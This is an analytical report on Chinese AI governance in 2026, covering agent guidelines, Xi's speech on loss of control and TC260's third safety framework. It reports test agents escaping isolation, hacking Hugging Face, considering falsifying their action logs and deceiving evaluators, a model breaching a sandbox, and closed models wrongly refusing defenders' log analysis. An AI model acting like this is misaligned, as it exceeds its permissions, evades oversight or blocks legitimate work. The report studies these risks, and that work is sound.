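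The CAC, the economic planner and the industry ministry issued the guidelines on 8 May. In Geopolitechs' translation, the guidelines divide an agent's decisions into three classes: those only the user may make, those the agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make alone. Users have a right to know what the agent decides alone, and they keep the final say over it. The agencies did not specify which decisions belong in which class. A cautious developer might let only the user sign contracts, require the agent to ask permission before each payment, and let it sort files freely.

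A user's final say over an agent matters little if it comes after the agent has acted. The Ministry of State Security's manual described giving an agent, or "lobster", orders at night and collecting the results in the morning. If the agent sends a foolish email to every customer overnight, they will have read it by the time the user wakes up and objects. To give the user real authority, the agent would have to ask before taking any step that nobody can undo, but if it asked too often, people would approve everything without reading.

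The agencies called for better tools to discover, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and for people and machines to review risky actions together. The text mostly calls for research and technical development and sets no deadlines, so The Straits Times slightly overstated these measures when it reported them as requirements on developers. *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, describes the text as a policy document that shows where regulators are heading.

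The guidelines also list "loss of operational control" alongside data poisoning, privacy leaks and software vulnerabilities. Here the term seems to mean an agent acting outside its instructions, and the remedies are technical, such as limiting permissions. This is very different from TC260's scenario of a machine that copies itself and competes with people for power. Geopolitechs observes that the agencies discussed loss of control but gave much more attention to deploying agents across the economy.

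How strictly an agent is regulated depends on where people use it. In sensitive sectors, regulators may require developers to register an agent, test it and recall it if it proves faulty. For entertainment and office work, regulators rely mostly on companies to assess themselves. This division is reasonable for the damage an agent does in its assigned job, since a bad medical decision matters more than a badly arranged meeting. But an office assistant with full control of a computer, which many people had given OpenClaw, can also do damage outside its assigned job.

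Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, recommended instead that developers test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities and commit in advance to stronger safeguards for any model that crossed a set threshold. A model able to copy itself would need those safeguards even if its only job was answering emails. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences planned a new version of the Model Law that would cover catastrophes from technical loss of control and explicitly include agents.

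Regulators had been firmer about AI companions a month earlier. On 10 April the CAC and four other agencies issued a binding regulation that forbids companies to offer virtual partners or family members to minors. But they weakened the draft's rule on human control, which had required a person to take over the conversation in an emergency, such as when a user talked of suicide. The final version requires companies only to take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

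TC260 then published a 90-page report on agents that described 11 threats and proposed eight new standards. Most of it concerned data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but it also proposed limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. On 1 July TC260 issued a practical guide to choosing, running and retiring agents, according to USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*. In November twenty organisations, including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, launched a voluntary convention on the development of agents. That month 人民网's *AI观察｜手机里预装的智能体，要“持证上岗”了* (2026) reported that agents preinstalled on new phones would have to be certified.

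### What the public thinks

The queues and the forwarded warnings show that many people were interested in agents and that some were uneasy, though not how common either feeling was among China's 1.4 billion people. Surveys could in principle measure this, but the two Chinese surveys with the most relevant questions, by Zeng and Sun in 2021 and by Corvino and Li in 2024, predate the lobster craze and covered narrow groups.

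Most respondents in 2021 saw an existential risk in strong AI, but the hopeful students in 2024 were asked about AI in general, so the two surveys don't show that fear gave way to optimism. Neither group resembled the retirees who queued at Tencent. Finding out whether Chinese people worry less than others would require asking similar samples in several countries the same question about the same technology.

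Even then, the comparison would need care. Polling companies often use online panels, which in China tend to under-represent older and rural people. These people may have less experience of AI and more reason to fear that it will leave them worse off. News coverage also affects people's answers. State media spent March 2026 explaining how to use an agent safely, so someone asked about the risks of AI would probably think first of a stolen password. Some respondents may hesitate to criticise a technology that the leadership promotes. Questions about regulation are especially hard to compare, because support for stricter rules can reflect fear of AI, trust in the government or both.

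Social media shows what people talk about better than it shows how many of them hold a view. On 8 March, "raising lobsters" was among the most discussed subjects on Weibo, China's nearest equivalent to X, according to Global Times' *China's state news media issues security warning over OpenClaw* (2026). The newspaper's example of a reaction, a comment admiring China's deep faith in technology, came from X, which people in mainland China can reach only by getting around the internet controls. Platforms choose how to rank topics and moderators remove posts, so a trending list partly reflects what the authorities are willing to let people discuss.

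Work and money featured prominently in public discussion of OpenClaw. One salesperson at the Shanghai conference claimed to have quit a job and to be earning hundreds or thousands of dollars a day from market analysis by a "lobster", or OpenClaw agent. Such stories spread easily because they suggest that anyone without an agent is missing out. People also swapped accounts of deleted emails and leaked personal information, according to NOWnews' *科技圈瘋養龍蝦、輝達推NemoClaw！中國國安部發「安全養殖手冊」*. Data theft and runaway agents are easy to confuse in these accounts, since a user whose private files appear online may not know whether a thief took them or the agent sent them by mistake.

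Fear of an AI that nobody could stop seems to have been less common, at least before OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. One reason, NDTV suggests, is that many people in China assume the state could deal with a rogue AI by unplugging it, cutting off the internet and detaining whoever was responsible. The pandemic lockdowns had shown that the government was able and willing to take measures on that scale. Such measures would probably stop an agent confined to Chinese data centres, but not copies running abroad.

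## July 2026: Xi Jinping warns of loss of control

On 17 July 2026 Xi gave the opening speech at the World AI Conference, which he attended in person for the first time (Vaid, 2026, *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*). Near the end he said that measures to prevent loss of control must keep up with the technology. Chinese scientists had argued this for years and TC260 had listed the danger in two catalogues, but neither could oblige a ministry to address it. Officials and companies study Xi's speeches for guidance, so a few words from him can change what they work on. They first have to decide what he meant, which foreign specialists disagree about.

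### The four points

Xi began with some questions, starting with how people should get along with machines that think. He then made four points. First, countries should share AI so that it drives growth. Here he encouraged "open source and openness" without saying whether this covers the most capable models. Second, countries should be alert to risk and keep AI controllable. Third, AI should not erode the diversity of civilisations. Fourth, countries should govern AI together through the United Nations and help poorer ones to catch up. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) report in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that twenty-nine countries had founded a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai the day before he spoke.

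In a four-sentence passage on risk, Xi said that AI should become a trusted tool for humanity. He said governments should take its "inherent and secondary risks" seriously, set up laws and systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, prevent abuse, and always keep AI under human control. He also opposed stretching the concept of national security and putting one country's security above another's, probably referring to American restrictions on Chinese technology.

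"Inherent and secondary" (内生和衍生) can also be translated as "endogenous and derivative". Inherent risks come from the technology, as when a model behaves unpredictably, and secondary risks come from its effects on people and society. Rebecca Arcesati, in DigiChina's forum on the speech, thinks the distinction might show that Xi is worried about flaws in the design of models. That is possible, but in the official catalogues TC260 counts biased data as an inherent risk, and in 2024 it listed AI that copies itself and seeks power under the risks of using AI instead of the inherent risks. Xi could therefore have used both words without thinking of misalignment.

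The three systems he asked for cover three stages of an emergency. A regulator might, for example, receive reports that an agent is getting around its limits, warn other companies that use the same model, and order them to suspend it. Xi didn't say which agency should do this or what would count as an emergency. TC260's 2025 guide to AI emergencies had no category for loss of control, so companies would have had to work out their own response.

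The official English translation weakens Xi's closing words. In it, he urges people to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In the Chinese, he says that the faster AI advances, the more firmly people must set its direction, the more precisely they must judge how to regulate it, and the more promptly they must improve measures against loss of control. He does not conclude that progress should slow down. Earlier in the speech, he compares AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, a calmer image than the "runaway wild horse" that China's UN ambassador used in 2023.

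The Chinese phrase, 防范失控, also has no object. Xi may have meant losing control of a particular system or of AI development as a whole.

### What was new

Most of the speech's language on risk was already several months or years old.

| Date | Occasion | What Xi or the official text said about risk | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | AI must always remain under human control | AI |
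| April 2025 | Politburo study session | "Unprecedented risks and challenges"; monitoring, early warning and emergency response | AI |
| 30 January 2026 | Politburo study session | The same three systems; "technological loss of control" (技术失控) | Industries of the future |
| 8 July 2026 | National science and technology conference | A "double-edged sword" effect that is increasingly evident | AI and other frontier technologies |
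| 17 July 2026 | World AI Conference | The same three systems; inherent and secondary risks; human control; measures against loss of control | AI |

The January session is the closest precedent. CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026) explains that an outside expert leads the Politburo in discussing a topic at these sessions, and that the choice of topic can show what the leadership considers important. January's topic was industries of the future, a much wider category than AI. The official news report, Xinhua's *Xi urges breakthroughs in development of industries of the future* (2026), led with breakthroughs and gaining a competitive edge.

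The text of the speech contains more about risk. In his fifth and last point, Xi (2026) told officials to prepare for "technological loss of control", ethical misconduct and data abuse. He wanted regulation to give new industries room to grow but still manage them well. In the same paragraph he called for stronger centralised leadership by the Party. In Shanghai, where many of his listeners were foreign leaders, he did not mention the Party.

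Arcesati considers July the first known time Xi spoke of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. In January, it had been one item in a list of new risks from new industries. In July, he raised it in the final passage of a public speech devoted to AI, where officials were much less likely to miss it. The full text of the speech was publicly available the same day.

### How official media retold the speech

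Official commentaries over the following weeks show which parts of the speech editors thought important. The day after the speech, the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published *推动人工智能以人为本、向上向善* (求是网, 2026), which follows Xi's text closely, often word for word. The commentator copied his closing sentence on direction and regulation but cut the clause about loss of control. The commentator also replaced Xi's statement that AI must always remain under human control with one that it must be "safe and controllable" (安全可控), an older and vaguer phrase.

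State television's Yuyuan Tantian account named openness as a key word of the speech. It quoted only one sentence from the passage on risk, which opposed overusing the concept of national security. Its writer said AI was turning from an assistant into something that decides and acts, but gave this as a reason for countries to test systems together and share responsibility for accidents.

The *People's Daily* was closer to the scientists' concerns. *China advances global AI governance in a comprehensive manner* (People's Daily, 2026), an English article that the newspaper distributed abroad in August, quoted Yoshua Bengio on the growing autonomy of AI systems and said his view matched China's belief in human control. In July, the newspaper's overseas edition interviewed Zhu Konglin about Xi's question on thinking machines. Zhu said that models and agents now produce results people cannot fully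 predict, and that AI must always serve people and never dominate them. He saw the danger in how people and AI interact, because he considered AI itself neither good nor evil.

In these few examples, writers addressing foreign readers emphasized human control more than those addressing Chinese readers. If that were the general pattern, it would suggest that Xi's warning was aimed partly at foreigners. But a commentator may drop a clause to save space, and TC260, which writes mainly for Chinese companies and regulators, gave loss of control considerable attention in its September catalogue.

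### Worry at the frontier

Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, sees a "subtle but meaningful" change in the leadership's position. She notes in DigiChina's forum that Chinese leaders used to mention safety at the end of a speech or in a general list, whereas Xi made it the second of his four points. She argues that when Chinese models lagged behind, officials saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and thought it enough to regulate what companies built with them. Now that Chinese models are close to the best, she says, Beijing is becoming more active on safety.

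Chinese models were close to the frontier by then. Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, released its very large Kimi K3 model on the day Xi spoke. That day, the British government's AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by as little as four months in offensive hacking, according to ASPI, and both of the open models it tested were Chinese. This gives Chinese leaders good reason to worry about criminals misusing a Chinese model, but less reason to worry about a model escaping control, because the institute measured models' hacking ability, not whether they follow instructions.

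Lu claims only that Beijing recognises that a country hoping to lead the world on AI has to engage with other countries' fears. She leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, an American institute, goes further, calling Xi's reference to safety groundbreaking (Graylin and colleagues). A leading safety researcher at the conference joked to him that Xi's safety remarks "could have been written by me".

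The speech gives the researcher less support than the joke suggests. It doesn't mention testing, deception, self-improvement or a system's goals. "Loss of control" could mean runaway AI, but it could also mean a software fault in a driverless lorry. The speech does show that Xi was willing to name the danger and wanted officials to prepare for it. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, expects this to lead to more testing of models' abilities before release and stricter rules on what companies may release.

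### Content first

Alvin Wang Graylin attended the same conference as Triolo and came away with nearly the opposite impression. Writing with colleagues, he reports that people close to China's regulators said "safety" in practice means security and control of information. Regulators want to keep politically sensitive material out of chatbots' answers and pay comparatively little attention to chemical or biological weapons. The developers he met mostly treat safety as compliance with rules. He concludes that foreign proposals about loss of control are unlikely to make much progress in China, and that those to stop criminals and terrorists have better prospects.

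The law is largely consistent with his view. According to NDTV, companies have no legal duty to test whether a model could help somebody make a chemical or biological weapon. Chan (2026) writes in *China is scared of AI* that policymakers are mainly worried about faked videos of leaders, forbidden opinions on Taiwan, emotional dependence on chatbots and unrest that could threaten the Party. Chan thinks they share Chinese companies' belief that AI will not rapidly improve itself for a long time, because China is short of computing power.

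However, this fits the Shanghai speech badly. Xi did not mention political content, public opinion or social stability in the passage on risk. The closest he came was his remark about humanity's common values. An official could use that remark to justify censorship, but Xi was mainly asking foreign countries to respect cultural differences.

Graylin, though, was describing what regulators and companies did, which a speech in July could not have changed by the end of the week. He and Triolo also seem to have drawn on different sources. Graylin relied on laboratory leaders and contacts near the regulators, while Triolo concentrated on the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tsinghua University and other institutions that work on safety. Graylin himself noticed that loss of control was getting more attention at some of these institutions. Both could be right if the concern had reached Xi and the specialists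 but not yet the officials who approve chatbots.

### Human judgement and the Party's tool

Arcesati suggests a wider interpretation, based on an essay published in *Qiushi* the day before Xi spoke. In *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology forever remain a tool of humans"), Wen Ping (2026) asks whether people will give up their own judgement and submit to whatever an algorithm recommends. "Wen Ping" is a pen name for commentaries, according to Sinocism's translation, so the essay carries more of the journal's authority than one scholar's opinion would.

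Wen argues against the belief that algorithms can and should run business, society and government. He blames this belief on a Western habit of judging everything by efficiency. Marx saw machines as products of human powers that should extend those powers. Wen applies this to AI, arguing that even the largest model remains an extension of human labour and intellect. He warns against people letting AI become their master. If AI decides who gets information, resources and opportunities, and the public can neither understand nor challenge its decisions, he argues, people turn into "data nodes". His remedies include laws, ethics reviews throughout a system's life, clear liability for companies and better public education about AI. He supports the argument with Confucius's saying that a gentleman is not a vessel, meaning that a person should not be limited to one function, as a utensil is.

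This is a real form of loss of control, and a shutdown button would not prevent it. Suppose a hospital's doctors can overrule an AI system but stop doing so because it is usually right and disagreeing takes time. After ten years, they may have lost control of the system because they can no longer tell when it is wrong, even though it never resisted them.

Similar ideas were common in China that summer. In People's Daily's overseas edition, Wang Meihua interpreted Xi's question about technology and ethics mostly as a warning that students were handing their thinking over to AI. A forum at the Shanghai conference had "human alignment" in its title. Yicai's *学者论道AI浪潮* (2026) reports that Tong Shijun, a philosopher, told the audience that AI could be an assistant or at most an agent, but never the master. Gong Ke, who heads a national AI strategy institute, said at the same forum that AI used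 to say wrong things and can now do wrong things, which is more dangerous.

Xi's wording is compatible with Wen's argument. Both call AI a tool, and Xi's first question was about how people should live with thinking machines. But Wen's Marxism hardly allows for a machine with aims of its own. In June, Yang Jianlei had made the same argument, partly in identical words, in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (红旗文稿, 2026), a collection of essays in another Party theory journal. Yang wrote that AI has no independent consciousness or values, and that confusions such as the panic about machines replacing humans could lead to strategic misjudgement.

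A program can disable its shutdown script without being conscious, so calling AI a tool is not a reason to ignore misalignment, though it may discourage officials from looking for it. Xi was more careful than Yang on this point, saying that AI should *become* (成为) a trusted tool, which leaves open the possibility that it will not.

*Qiushi* had changed its emphasis by November. It warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative publication. Some readers took the article as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy, and it did not call for slowing down. Even so, the journal's concern in July had been that people would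 surrender their judgement to a tool, and it was now discussing a system with goals of its own. The two concerns are compatible, and Arcesati's interpretation of July allows for both.

The wider interpretation also raises the question of who is supposed to be in control. Sheehan and Singer suggested in 2025 that the Party takes runaway AI seriously partly because it would escape the Party's control too. Xi's call for centralised leadership in his January speech supports the idea that the Party expects to exercise any control on humanity's behalf. Wen says the public must be able to question algorithms, but he proposes liability for platforms and developers and doesn't discuss what happens when a government office's algorithm rejects a housing application. A system that perfectly followed officials' orders would be under human control, in Xi's phrase, even if the people it judged had no control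 over it.

### Control against speed

Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, builds a general theory from this ambiguity in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026). In her account, Americans argue about safety and speed, meaning how fast the most capable models should advance and how much evidence developers need before releasing one. The main Chinese argument is about control and speed. Control means the Party's command of information, data and social order, and speed refers especially to how quickly people and businesses adopt AI.

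In Lee's account, the Ministry of State Security and the CAC are responsible for control, while the economic planner and the industry ministry promote speed, helped by local officials who want to show that their areas are using AI. Her clearest evidence is the security minister's September essay, which begins with political security. She recognises that a smaller group of scientists and officials worries about frontier risks, but thinks it has far less power than either side.

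The theory explains how the State Council can set high adoption targets for AI agents while the CAC shuts down chatbots. The government wants AI to be used everywhere and also wants to supervise it. The New York Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) reports that warnings of an AI catastrophe feel remote to many people in China, which the theory also helps to explain. Anyone who assumes that the state could unplug a rogue AI will see the Party's control of society as a safety measure.

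The division fits the ministries less well, as Lee partly admits. She notes that the industry ministry helped issue the rules on labelling AI content and that the CAC supervises the committee behind the safety framework. Recent events make the division even less clear, since the industry ministry was the first to warn about OpenClaw and the CAC's chief engineer had promised to keep putting development first.

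The word "against" is also doubtful. Lee reports that the security minister regards security as the political condition for continued development, and Xi's horse is supposed to be both fast and steady. Officials may still have to choose between security and development in practice, but they do not describe the choice as Lee does.

A more basic problem is that the theory distinguishes the Chinese debate from the American one only if "control" means the Party's control. That definition leaves out much of what Xi said in July, because measures to keep a malfunctioning system in check are not mainly about information or social order. The theory covers the speech if "control" also includes people's ability to direct and stop a machine, but then much of the Chinese debate is about safety and speed too. For example, a regulator who wants an agent to ask permission before each payment is slowing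 adoption to prevent an accident, and an American engineer could make the same argument.

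## July–September 2026: the Hugging Face break-in and the third safety framework

On 21 July 2026, four days after Xi's speech, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents being tested on their hacking skills had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, the South Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun (2026) reported. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, the agents were trying to complete impossible tasks, and none alerted a person. METR, an American group that evaluates AI systems, later found that at least a fifth of the roughly 1,200 agents had been interested in altering the records of their actions.

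China's warnings about OpenClaw that spring had mostly concerned thieves and careless owners. In July, the agents attacked Hugging Face with no thief involved and without anyone telling them to. They pursued a good test result by means their developer did not want, which is misalignment. The developer failed to stop them for a time, but the loss of control was limited because the agents depended on computers that people could switch off.

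### How Chinese commentators told the story

The science ministry's newspaper, *Science and Technology Daily*, published a sober account on 29 August, based on the investigators' reports. It stressed that no person had ordered the attack and said AI safety research now had to find ways to notice such behaviour in time and to stop agents from making things worse by working together. The newspaper proposed no new rules, and ChinaTalk suggests that AI-related cyber threats may not yet be a top priority for decision-makers, though a news report is weak evidence for that. Three days later, according to Outlook India, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the CAC, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape isolated environments and attack real systems. This closely matches what happened in July.

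Other outlets turned the incident into a story about national rivalry. State-led accounts on Weibo promoted hashtags about OpenAI losing control of its model and Hugging Face seeking help from a Chinese one. Anquan Neican, a cybersecurity think tank, concluded that Chinese models were better than American ones at cyber defence. ChinaTalk argues that the government may not have ordered this coverage, because Chinese media know that nationalism attracts an audience. The hashtags probably introduced the idea of an out-of-control AI to many people who would never read a technical standard, but they presented it as an American failing.

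### Did a Chinese model save the day?

Xinhua wrote that a Chinese model had "saved the day" (救场), referring to GLM-5.2, which the company Z.ai had released as an open model in June. Hugging Face's engineers needed to work out from their computers' logs what the intruders had done. When they gave the details to leading closed models, the safeguards mistook the work for an attempted attack and blocked it. The engineers then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* names Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable among the closed models that refused.

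Accounts differ on whether GLM-5.2 helped to stop the attack or only to study it. Yacine Jernite, who leads machine learning at Hugging Face, told CNBC that using the model to analyse the attack had allowed the company to contain it very quickly. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel found no evidence in either OpenAI's technical report or the independent one that open models had provided significant defence during the attack. ChinaTalk concludes that GLM-5.2 mostly helped to reconstruct events afterwards.

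These accounts may be closer than they look. If the company can tell from the logs which passwords an intruder copied, it can change them and prevent a second break-in, which is a kind of containment even though the first break-in succeeded. Jernite is in a good position to know what the engineers did, but Hugging Face's business depends on open models, and two detailed reports seem to contain nothing that supports "saved the day". The evidence better supports "helped to investigate".

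GLM-5.2 was useful because it did not refuse to analyze the attack and because Hugging Face could run it without sending the logs to anyone else. Neither advantage depends on the model being Chinese, and neither shows that it is safe, since a model that analyzes an attack for a defender may do the same for a criminal. Even Zhang Yue of Shandong University, the expert Xinhua quoted, said the critical question was whether people could adequately understand, verify and supervise increasingly complex systems.

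On 7 August, Reuters reported that a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had reached the internet from an isolated environment while the American company Frontier Security was testing it. This contradicted the idea, then less than three weeks old, that only American models escape. According to Seoul Shinmun, the model had found a mistake in the environment's settings and used information from a public website to solve its task. It did not hack anyone, so this was a milder case than OpenAI's or those in which models from Anthropic and Meta got into other organisations' systems. But anyone can download and modify Kimi K3. A later Reuters report, carried by NDTV, describes Kimi K3 getting past a test environment of the British AI Security Institute, which may be the same episode.

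Some Chinese coverage no longer had a national angle by late September. The local broadcaster Qingzhou Radio and Television (2026) carried an article about the UN scientific panel on AI's brief on the break-in. The article describes how an agent broke out of isolation, deceived its evaluators and tried to hide its cheating, and its headline is a question about how countries can hold the line together.

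### Tireless agents and AI guards

Zhou Hongyi, co-founder of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, focused more on the agents' persistence than on which country they came from. A human hacker who fails several hundred times may get tired or decide the target is not worth the effort. An agent can read the error message, adjust its approach and try again, so it does not need great skill at every step.

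If each attempt has one chance in ten thousand of working, a person who gives up after 300 attempts will succeed about 3% of the time, while agents that make 30,000 will succeed about 95% of the time. This assumes that the attempts are independent, which is rarely quite true, but it shows why Zhou thinks AI has changed the cost of an attack as well as the attacker's abilities.

Zhou wants companies to set hard limits in advance on an agent's running time, computing power, permissions and network access, with a circuit breaker that stops the agent as soon as it behaves abnormally. These limits work even when nobody understands the agent's reasoning. But persistence also makes agents useful, so a firm that sells them for long tasks will be reluctant to set the limits low.

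Zhou also rejected the patriotic lesson. He argued that companies in fields such as finance and healthcare need models they can run locally and control independently, because they cannot upload sensitive data just anywhere when something goes wrong. "Control" here means independence from a supplier, the older sense of 可控. He also recommended that companies have a dedicated security agent to monitor their other agents. Security companies would benefit from this advice, but it may still be right.

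Huang Wenhong, a researcher at an institute under the industry ministry, made a similar case in *Science and Technology Daily*. Agents can probe a system around the clock and switch quickly between lines of attack, so he concluded that defenders must use AI against them. He wants defenders to detect suspicious behaviour at machine speed, record everything agents do, isolate them automatically and treat every agent as a potential insider threat.

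Huang is probably right that people alone would be too slow, but an AI guard may have the same weaknesses as the agents it watches. OpenAI's agents left each other notes, and some considered falsifying their records, so a guard would need logs that the agents could not write to or delete. China has been testing AI in this role. The Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo (2026) described national trials in which 251 teams from 151 organisations looked for vulnerabilities, detected attacks and tried to identify AI agents that were behaving suspiciously.

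On 30 July the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) described a Tsinghua University team's framework for predicting when AI will behave in uncontrolled ways, using the break-in as its opening example.

### The third framework on deception and disobedience

TC260 released the third edition of its safety framework on 14 September, at the opening of China's cybersecurity week. Among other changes, the new edition gives agents and robots their own categories of risk. Wen Yuheng, the law scholar, told CCTV News that this reflected a structural shift in governance. He said earlier technology mostly carried information from the physical world into the virtual one, whereas an agent's online actions can now affect the physical world.

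TC260 writes that models have broken out of isolation to improve their test scores and intruded into real systems outside, a clear reference to the summer's events. Unlike the Weibo hashtags, the text names no company or country.

This example belongs to a risk that the drafters call "behaviour that departs from expectations" (行为偏离预期). To complete a task, a model may break rules, obtain permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get around safeguards. It may even deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. In 2024 TC260 had imagined a self-aware machine competing with humanity for power. The 2026 explanation involves only a model that goes too far to complete a task, which is much closer to how alignment researchers explain such behaviour.

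TC260 counts this as an inherent risk of models. That partly supports Rebecca Arcesati's suggestion that Xi's phrase "inherent risks" could refer to flaws in the models' design, though it cannot prove what he meant two months earlier. TC260 still lists AI escaping human control altogether among the secondary risks. The separation makes sense because deception is a fault in the model itself, while the damage from losing control also depends on how much society relies on AI.

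The drafters apply the same distinction to hacking. One entry covers misuse, in which people tell an AI in ordinary language to attack others. Another covers agents that decide on their own to attack while pursuing a legitimate goal, which in serious cases could cause large-scale incidents without warning. TC260 explains that a model's faulty reasoning can lead directly to real operations when its behavioural limits, isolation and real-time monitoring are all inadequate.

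The countermeasures include an appendix on managing agents, which the South Korean news site OhmyNews (2026) compares to a personnel system. Each agent receives its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person approves its high-risk operations. When the operator retires an agent, they revoke its credentials and shut down any of its processes that are still running. Unique identities would help investigators establish which agent did what. Limited permissions would have helped less in July, because OpenAI's agents obtained access that nobody had granted. Human approval likewise protects people only if the agent cannot act without it.

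Testing is the other main remedy. Li Yangchun, whose institute helped draft the framework, told CCTV News that companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results and regulators would do spot checks. He also said testers should keep adjusting what they test as the technology changes.

TC260 itself identifies the weakness in this remedy, which is that models able to recognise a test cast doubt on the validity of safety evaluations. Three layers of testing can catch a careless company, but a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test may pass all three. Inspectors would learn more from records of what an agent does in ordinary use, provided the agent could not alter them.

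### A "self-accelerating trend"

TC260 makes the boldest claim in the preface, where it says AI "has already shown" a self-accelerating trend in which models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves.

Recursive self-improvement accelerates because each system helps to build its successor. Suppose a laboratory takes twelve months to develop one model, eight to develop the next with that model's help, then five, then three. A regulator that updates its catalogue once a year would soon be several generations behind. The sudden "leap" that TC260 described in 2025 could surprise regulators once, whereas with acceleration they may see every step and still have less and less time to respond.

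TC260 presents AI's self-improvement as fact but leaves open whether it will exceed human control. The preface gives no figures for how fast this is happening, so readers cannot judge how urgent the drafters think it is. The worry may concern Chinese laboratories as well as American ones. Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke, in The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, cites researcher Zilan Qian's argument that China is further along with self-improving AI than many Westerners realise, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it.

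For fast-moving risks in general, TC260 proposes governance that "runs alongside" (随行伴跑) the technology and is constantly revised. It also asks developers to check safety during training, as the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. This request is more relevant to self-improvement, because a model could help build its successor long before the public sees either.

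Thorbecke thinks TC260 was clearly addressing Western readers, since it also published the framework in English. This is weak evidence, because the 2024 edition had an English version too, and Sheehan and Singer judged that the second edition was mainly for a domestic audience. But the Foreign Ministry did use the document abroad. PTI reported that its spokesman cited it the next day when asked about American warnings.

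### Biology and open models

That September, four days before the framework was published, a brief in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the CAC had flagged both loss of control and the risks of combining AI with biology. In the framework's principles, TC260 calls for work on internationally acceptable rules for "catastrophic risks" (灾难性风险) and for prompt action against threats to human survival. These aims are broad enough to cover an engineered pandemic, but they do not specify what a laboratory should do. The most specific precaution in the framework's earlier editions was to keep sensitive biological data out of training.

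A second precaution is to watch how people use a model. Anthropic discovered in 2026 that someone had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and it banned the accounts involved, according to CBS News. Anthropic could do this because Claude runs under its supervision. If the same person had downloaded an open-weight model, its developer would probably not have seen how they used it.

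TC260 is more direct about this difference than before. In 2025 it warned that open models made it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. Under the heading "unreliable safety mechanisms", it now gives the technical reason, which is that people may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and no single update can repair every copy.

According to the same entry, the makers of closed models design the safeguards alone, outsiders can hardly audit them, users cannot adjust them, and the safeguards are poor at telling one situation from another. The entry does not mention Hugging Face, but the last two complaints describe its experience with the American models almost exactly.

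For dangerous models, the open ones' faults are more serious than the closed ones' because they are harder to reverse. A closed model's safeguard that wrongly refuses a security engineer wastes time and may delay the response to an attack, but the company can fix it the following week. Once someone has removed the safeguards from a dangerous open model and passed it on, nobody can reverse this. For weaker models, the closed ones' faults may well matter more, because there is little harm for a safeguard to prevent.

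The proposed countermeasures rely heavily on inspection. NDTV reports that Chinese standards envisage outside evaluators and security researchers testing and auditing open models. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre which helped draft the framework, told CCTV News that China urgently needed regular professional tests to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to check the strength of safeguards. Like the assessments proposed in 2025, such tests are better at finding hidden defects than at preventing deliberate misuse.

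### Three editions compared

| | 1.0 (September 2024) | 2.0 (September 2025) | 3.0 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Recommends alignment algorithms, mainly against bias and ethical risks | Includes value alignment among the requirements for trustworthy AI | Lists deception, hidden abilities and refused instructions as inherent risks, with reported cases |
| Loss of control | A self-aware, power-seeking AI comes last among the ethical risks; proposes emergency controls for key sectors | Becomes a governance principle; adds a sudden "leap" in intelligence, circuit breakers and one-click control | Applies the principle to agents in particular; adds self-acceleration and attacks that agents start themselves |
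| Open models | Mostly a remedy for foreign supply cuts, though flaws may spread between models | Warns of inherited defects and malicious retraining; proposes better assessment of defects | Warns that users can remove safeguards and that no update reaches every copy; relies heavily on testing |

The framework's treatment of misalignment changed most between the second and third editions, once TC260 had real incidents to describe. TC260 had given loss of control more prominence a year earlier, before there was much evidence. The framework's account of open models has improved with each edition, but its proposed remedies have not improved as much.

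### What a non-binding framework can do

A company that ignores the framework breaks no law, though regulators may still judge companies by it. Wen also told CCTV News that customers may trust a company more if it follows the framework. As an incentive, the drafters offer regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under supervision. According to OhmyNews, the framework describes conditions under which participants could escape liability.

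The binding rules are in China's regulation on generative AI, which applies to companies that serve the public. Zhao explains in The Indian Express that the regulation lets regulators inspect training data and algorithms, but gives no outside evaluator a legal right to continuously monitor a model during training. If agents escaped from a private test at a Chinese laboratory, the police could investigate any break-in, but the regulation might barely cover the test itself.

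Parts of the earlier editions have nevertheless led to standards. The clearest examples are the standards on labelling AI-generated content, which Sheehan and Singer of the Carnegie Endowment describe. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) found that plans for technical standards also included frontier risks by early 2025. The call for emergency response led to TC260's 2025 guide. TC260 also began turning the five grades of risk into a formal standard in 2025, and they appear again as principles in an appendix to the 2026 edition.

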